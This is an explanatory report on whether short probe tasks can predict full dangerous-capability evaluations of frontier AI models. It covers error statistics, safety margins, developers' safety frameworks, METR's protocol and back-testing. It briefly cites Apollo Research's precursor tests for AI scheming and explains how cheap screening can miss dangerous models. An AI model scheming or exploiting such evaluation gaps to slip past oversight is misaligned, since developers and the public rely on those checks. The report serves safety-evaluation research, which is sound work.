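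Chance variation limits how small a change the probe can detect. A score of 50% on 100 random tasks has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the developer draws new tasks for each checkpoint (a saved version of the model), the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 7 points. A rise must reach about 14 points to stand out from chance, or 7 points with 400 tasks. Reusing the same tasks reduces the noise further, since an unusually hard selection lowers both scores. Even with the alarm threshold set at 14 points, 40 checkpoints would produce about one false alarm on average if the model never improved.

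The developer should also compare each checkpoint with the last one that had a full evaluation, rather than with the one just before it. If the score rises by 2 points at each checkpoint, no single step looks unusual, but ten steps add up to 20 points. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company looks for material changes since the last checkpoint it fully assessed.

### Skipping the full evaluation

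The most demanding use of a prediction is to skip the full evaluation because the probe result looks safe. The developer needs to know the chance that this particular model is over the danger threshold, and may not discover that a prediction of safety was wrong until the model does harm.

Suppose the threshold is 50 and the predicted score is 40. If the prediction error has a standard deviation of 4.8 points, the model would have to score 2.1 standard deviations above its prediction to reach the threshold, which has a probability of about 2%. If that standard deviation doubles because the model is of a new kind, the 10-point gap is 1.04 standard deviations, and the probability rises to about 15%.

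The table gives the margin, in points below the threshold, that keeps this probability at a chosen level.

| Chance of being over the threshold | Margin with a mean absolute error of 3.8 | Margin with a mean absolute error of 7.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 16 |
| 2% | 10 | 20 |
| 1% | 11 | 22 |
| 0.1% | 15 | 29 |

Bias in the predictor is as harmful as a larger error. If the predictor underrates strong models by 5 points on average, a strong model predicted to score 10 points below the threshold will on average score only 5 points below it, and the chance that it exceeds the threshold is again about 15%.

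The calculation also assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution even far from the average, which is hard to check. If they do, a set of 14 held-out models, as in PACE, has less than a one-in-four chance of containing even one underestimate of 10 points or more, so it can't establish whether the true probability of such an underestimate is 2% or 5%.

A 2% risk also adds up over repeated decisions. If a developer skips the full evaluation for 20 models, each with an independent 2% chance of being over the threshold, there is a 33% chance that at least one of them is over it.

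The money saved by probing first is, on its own, a poor reason to skip the full evaluation of a model that might be dangerous. In the cost example, probing first saves $79,000 per model and lets 80% of models skip the full evaluation. If 2% of those are over the threshold, the developer wrongly skips 1.6% of all models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If the loss is $100 billion, the expected loss exceeds the saving when more than about one in 20,000 wrongly skipped models leads to a harm that the full evaluation would have prevented, and nobody can measure a probability that small.

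### What developers' rules allow

OpenAI's rules come closest to letting a short probe decide whether a model has a dangerous capability. Every model they cover goes through "Scalable Evaluations", automated tests of "proxies that approximate whether a capability threshold has been crossed". OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance. If a model stays below these thresholds, an internal advisory group may decide that it lacks the capability and "recommend no further action". The group can also ask for a "Deep Dive", such as testing by human experts or a laboratory study. A low result on a proxy can therefore end the testing, although OpenAI's automated tests may be far more extensive than a short probe.

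OpenAI reduces the risk of a miss by testing with the strongest available settings and scaffolds, and with a version of the model that almost never refuses. It still treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model might do in real use. It aims for tests with high precision and high recall but gives no figures for either or for a safety margin.

When OpenAI derives a model from one already below its "High" level, the new model ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have risen significantly. A short probe could provide that reason. This would be a modest use of the probe, since the model might otherwise not be tested at all.

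Google DeepMind is stricter about new models, requiring a full assessment before the first external release of each new frontier model. For later versions, it first looks for a material increase in ability, using information such as the model's size, origin and general benchmark scores. It may then run "light-weight versions" of its dangerous-capability tests to confirm that the model remains below the danger levels. It requires another full assessment only if the model has become materially more capable and this could undermine the reasons for considering its risk acceptable.

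Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" below its Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. An alert should come early enough that no model reaches a critical level before the next full assessment. The company calls the gap a safety buffer but doesn't give its size. The company may test more often or move the thresholds if progress speeds up.

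The company's one exception for new models covers low-risk releases, such as a release to a few trusted testers. It may skip the full assessment if it judges that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a dangerous level. This is a better reason to skip the assessment than a reassuring probe result, because the decision doesn't depend on a prediction being right.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separated a less intensive "Preliminary Assessment" from a thorough "Comprehensive Assessment". In the current version, 3.4 (2026), Anthropic says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. It publishes a general risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those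 it has already analysed. The policy does not set a probe score for that judgement.

### How safety margins became less exact

Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer in *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently training uses it. If reaching the danger level takes at least six times the effective compute at which a warning appears, and the developer tests after every fourfold increase, at least one test will fall between the warning and the danger.

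It is hard to know whether the warning comes sixfold early. In October 2024, Anthropic reported in its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. It couldn't make confident predictions with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It dropped the fixed buffer that month, explaining that the science of evaluation was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions" about the right size.

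Anthropic considered the risk minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might be needed later. A jump like the one on Zero Energy, from no successes to success in every completed run, makes a fixed buffer unreliable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes in capabilities and propensities with scale among the limitations of its misalignment assessment.

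METR's 2024 protocol for testing how well models act on their own took a different approach to margins. It was meant to cost a few million dollars and take a small team about a month. Tasks fell into seven levels by how long they take people, from a few minutes to a month of work. Evaluators added up the model's average success rates on the levels to get a total, L, and converted it to hours:

H = 4ᴸ / 60

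A model that solved every task of up to an hour and nothing longer would get L = 3 and H = 64/60, or just over one hour. METR offered one hour as a very conservative limit, below which it thought a model was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a further fourfold increase in scale.

The protocol also required that if the 95% interval for a score included the threshold, evaluators either rerun all the tasks until the interval fell below the threshold, correcting for stopping early, or treat the model as above it. The same rule would suit a probe. In the example above, a predicted score of 40 has a 95% interval of about 31 to 49 with the smaller error, which is entirely below the threshold of 50, and about 21 to 59 with the larger error, which includes it.

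Agents have since far exceeded the one-hour limit. In 2024, METR already wanted cheaper approximations with a roughly known relationship to the full results, so that evaluators could save the full protocol for the highest-stakes decisions.

### For and against cheap screening

The main argument for screening models with short probes is that developers release models too often to evaluate each one thoroughly. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* points out that models now improve more frequently, sometimes without a major new training run, and that automated tests can keep up. Anthropic's experience gives some support. It found that evaluating every three months led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive testing and better methods, so it extended the interval to six months. Short probes could be used to screen models during the longer gaps between evaluations.

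Screening with short probe tasks can also give earlier warning. OpenAI issued a provisional warning about Astra on August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), based on internal evaluations from the previous few days and on expert assessments. The final rating followed on September 1.

OpenAI acted on the provisional judgement without waiting those 25 days. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security to work involving the model. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity, and many research jobs stayed paused until they met the new standard. A false alarm would therefore have wasted money and research time, but OpenAI could have lifted the restrictions afterwards.

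The early signal was right for Astra, but one case doesn't show how often early results wrongly suggest that a model is safe.

Apollo Research makes the main objection to screening with short probe tasks most directly. It found unacceptable rates of misses in its own precursor tests, and calls their predictive power "clearly insufficient" for high-stakes decisions. Anthropic raised a related problem in 2024 when it stopped specifying its evaluations in advance, arguing that predefined tests may miss emerging risks or give a warning well before a model is dangerous.

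Supporters and critics of probes disagree less than they seem to, because the strongest arguments for probes concern adding tests for models and checkpoints that would otherwise get none, while the strongest arguments against them concern replacing a full evaluation. A sensible rule is to bring forward the full evaluation and the protections when a probe result is alarming, but not to cancel either when it is reassuring.

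This rule gives up most of the savings on models that are safe. Skipping the full evaluation may be reasonable for a small model well below the frontier if several more capable models have already passed it. The probe is least reliable for a new frontier model, where a miss could also do the most harm.

### Testing the predictor on future models

A developer can find out how far to trust a predictor by back-testing it, which means comparing its past predictions with what later happened. Apollo Research hopes that other evaluators will use its comparison of precursor and scheming tests as a model for this. But it made that comparison after both sets of results existed. A stricter test would fix the predictions in advance:

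1. **Freeze the predictor before the new model exists.** Record the tasks, scaffold, token limit, formula, danger threshold and alarm line. If the tasks must stay secret, give a copy to an outside organisation.
2. **Record each prediction before running the full evaluation.** Include a 95% range as well as a single score.
3. **Fully evaluate models that the probe rated safe.** Otherwise nobody will find the misses. If there are too many, evaluate a random sample.
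4. **Make the same predictions by trivial methods.** These should include the previous model's score, the average of recent models, a prediction from the general capability score, and a random sample of the target's tasks at the same cost, where the target allows one.
5. **Report misses and false alarms as counts, with intervals.** An average error can hide the one model that mattered.
6. **Refit on a schedule set in advance.** Each refitted predictor then starts a new test, and the old one keeps its record.

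The intervals will be wide. Suppose the developer tests 12 new models, four turn out to be dangerous, and the probe misses one of those four. The miss rate is 25%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 81%. If the probe had caught all four, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the miss rate would still be 53%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2% would take about 150 dangerous models without a miss. Astra was the first model that OpenAI designated Critical for cyber ability, so a back-test at that level would have included only one dangerous model.

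Sampling the models that the probe rated safe also leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a developer fully evaluates 10 of 40 such models and finds one dangerous, the best estimate is that four of the 40 are dangerous. But that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

Checking results against the recorded ranges is quicker, because every model counts, dangerous or not. If the 95% ranges are accurate, about one result in 20 will fall outside them. With 12 models, three or more results would fall outside only about 2% of the time, so three would be good evidence that the ranges are too narrow. The developer should then widen its safety margins, even if the probe hasn't yet missed a dangerous model.

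METR warned in 2024 that when a model crosses a threshold, its developer may be under intense pressure to build new evaluations that give the result it wants. A developer could likewise refit a predictor after each inconvenient alarm, and fixing the schedule in advance guards against this. Google DeepMind's rules allow the company to change an alert threshold that a model has reached if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable. Changing the threshold may be a reasonable response to a false alarm, but the alarm should stay in the record.

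Developers already have some of the data for such a test. OpenAI uses its Deep Dives to check its automated test results, so it has both automated and thorough results for the same models. But if it chooses models for Deep Dives mainly because their automated results look worrying, the comparison will reveal false alarms but few of the misses. Adding a few randomly chosen models with reassuring automated results would help fill that gap.
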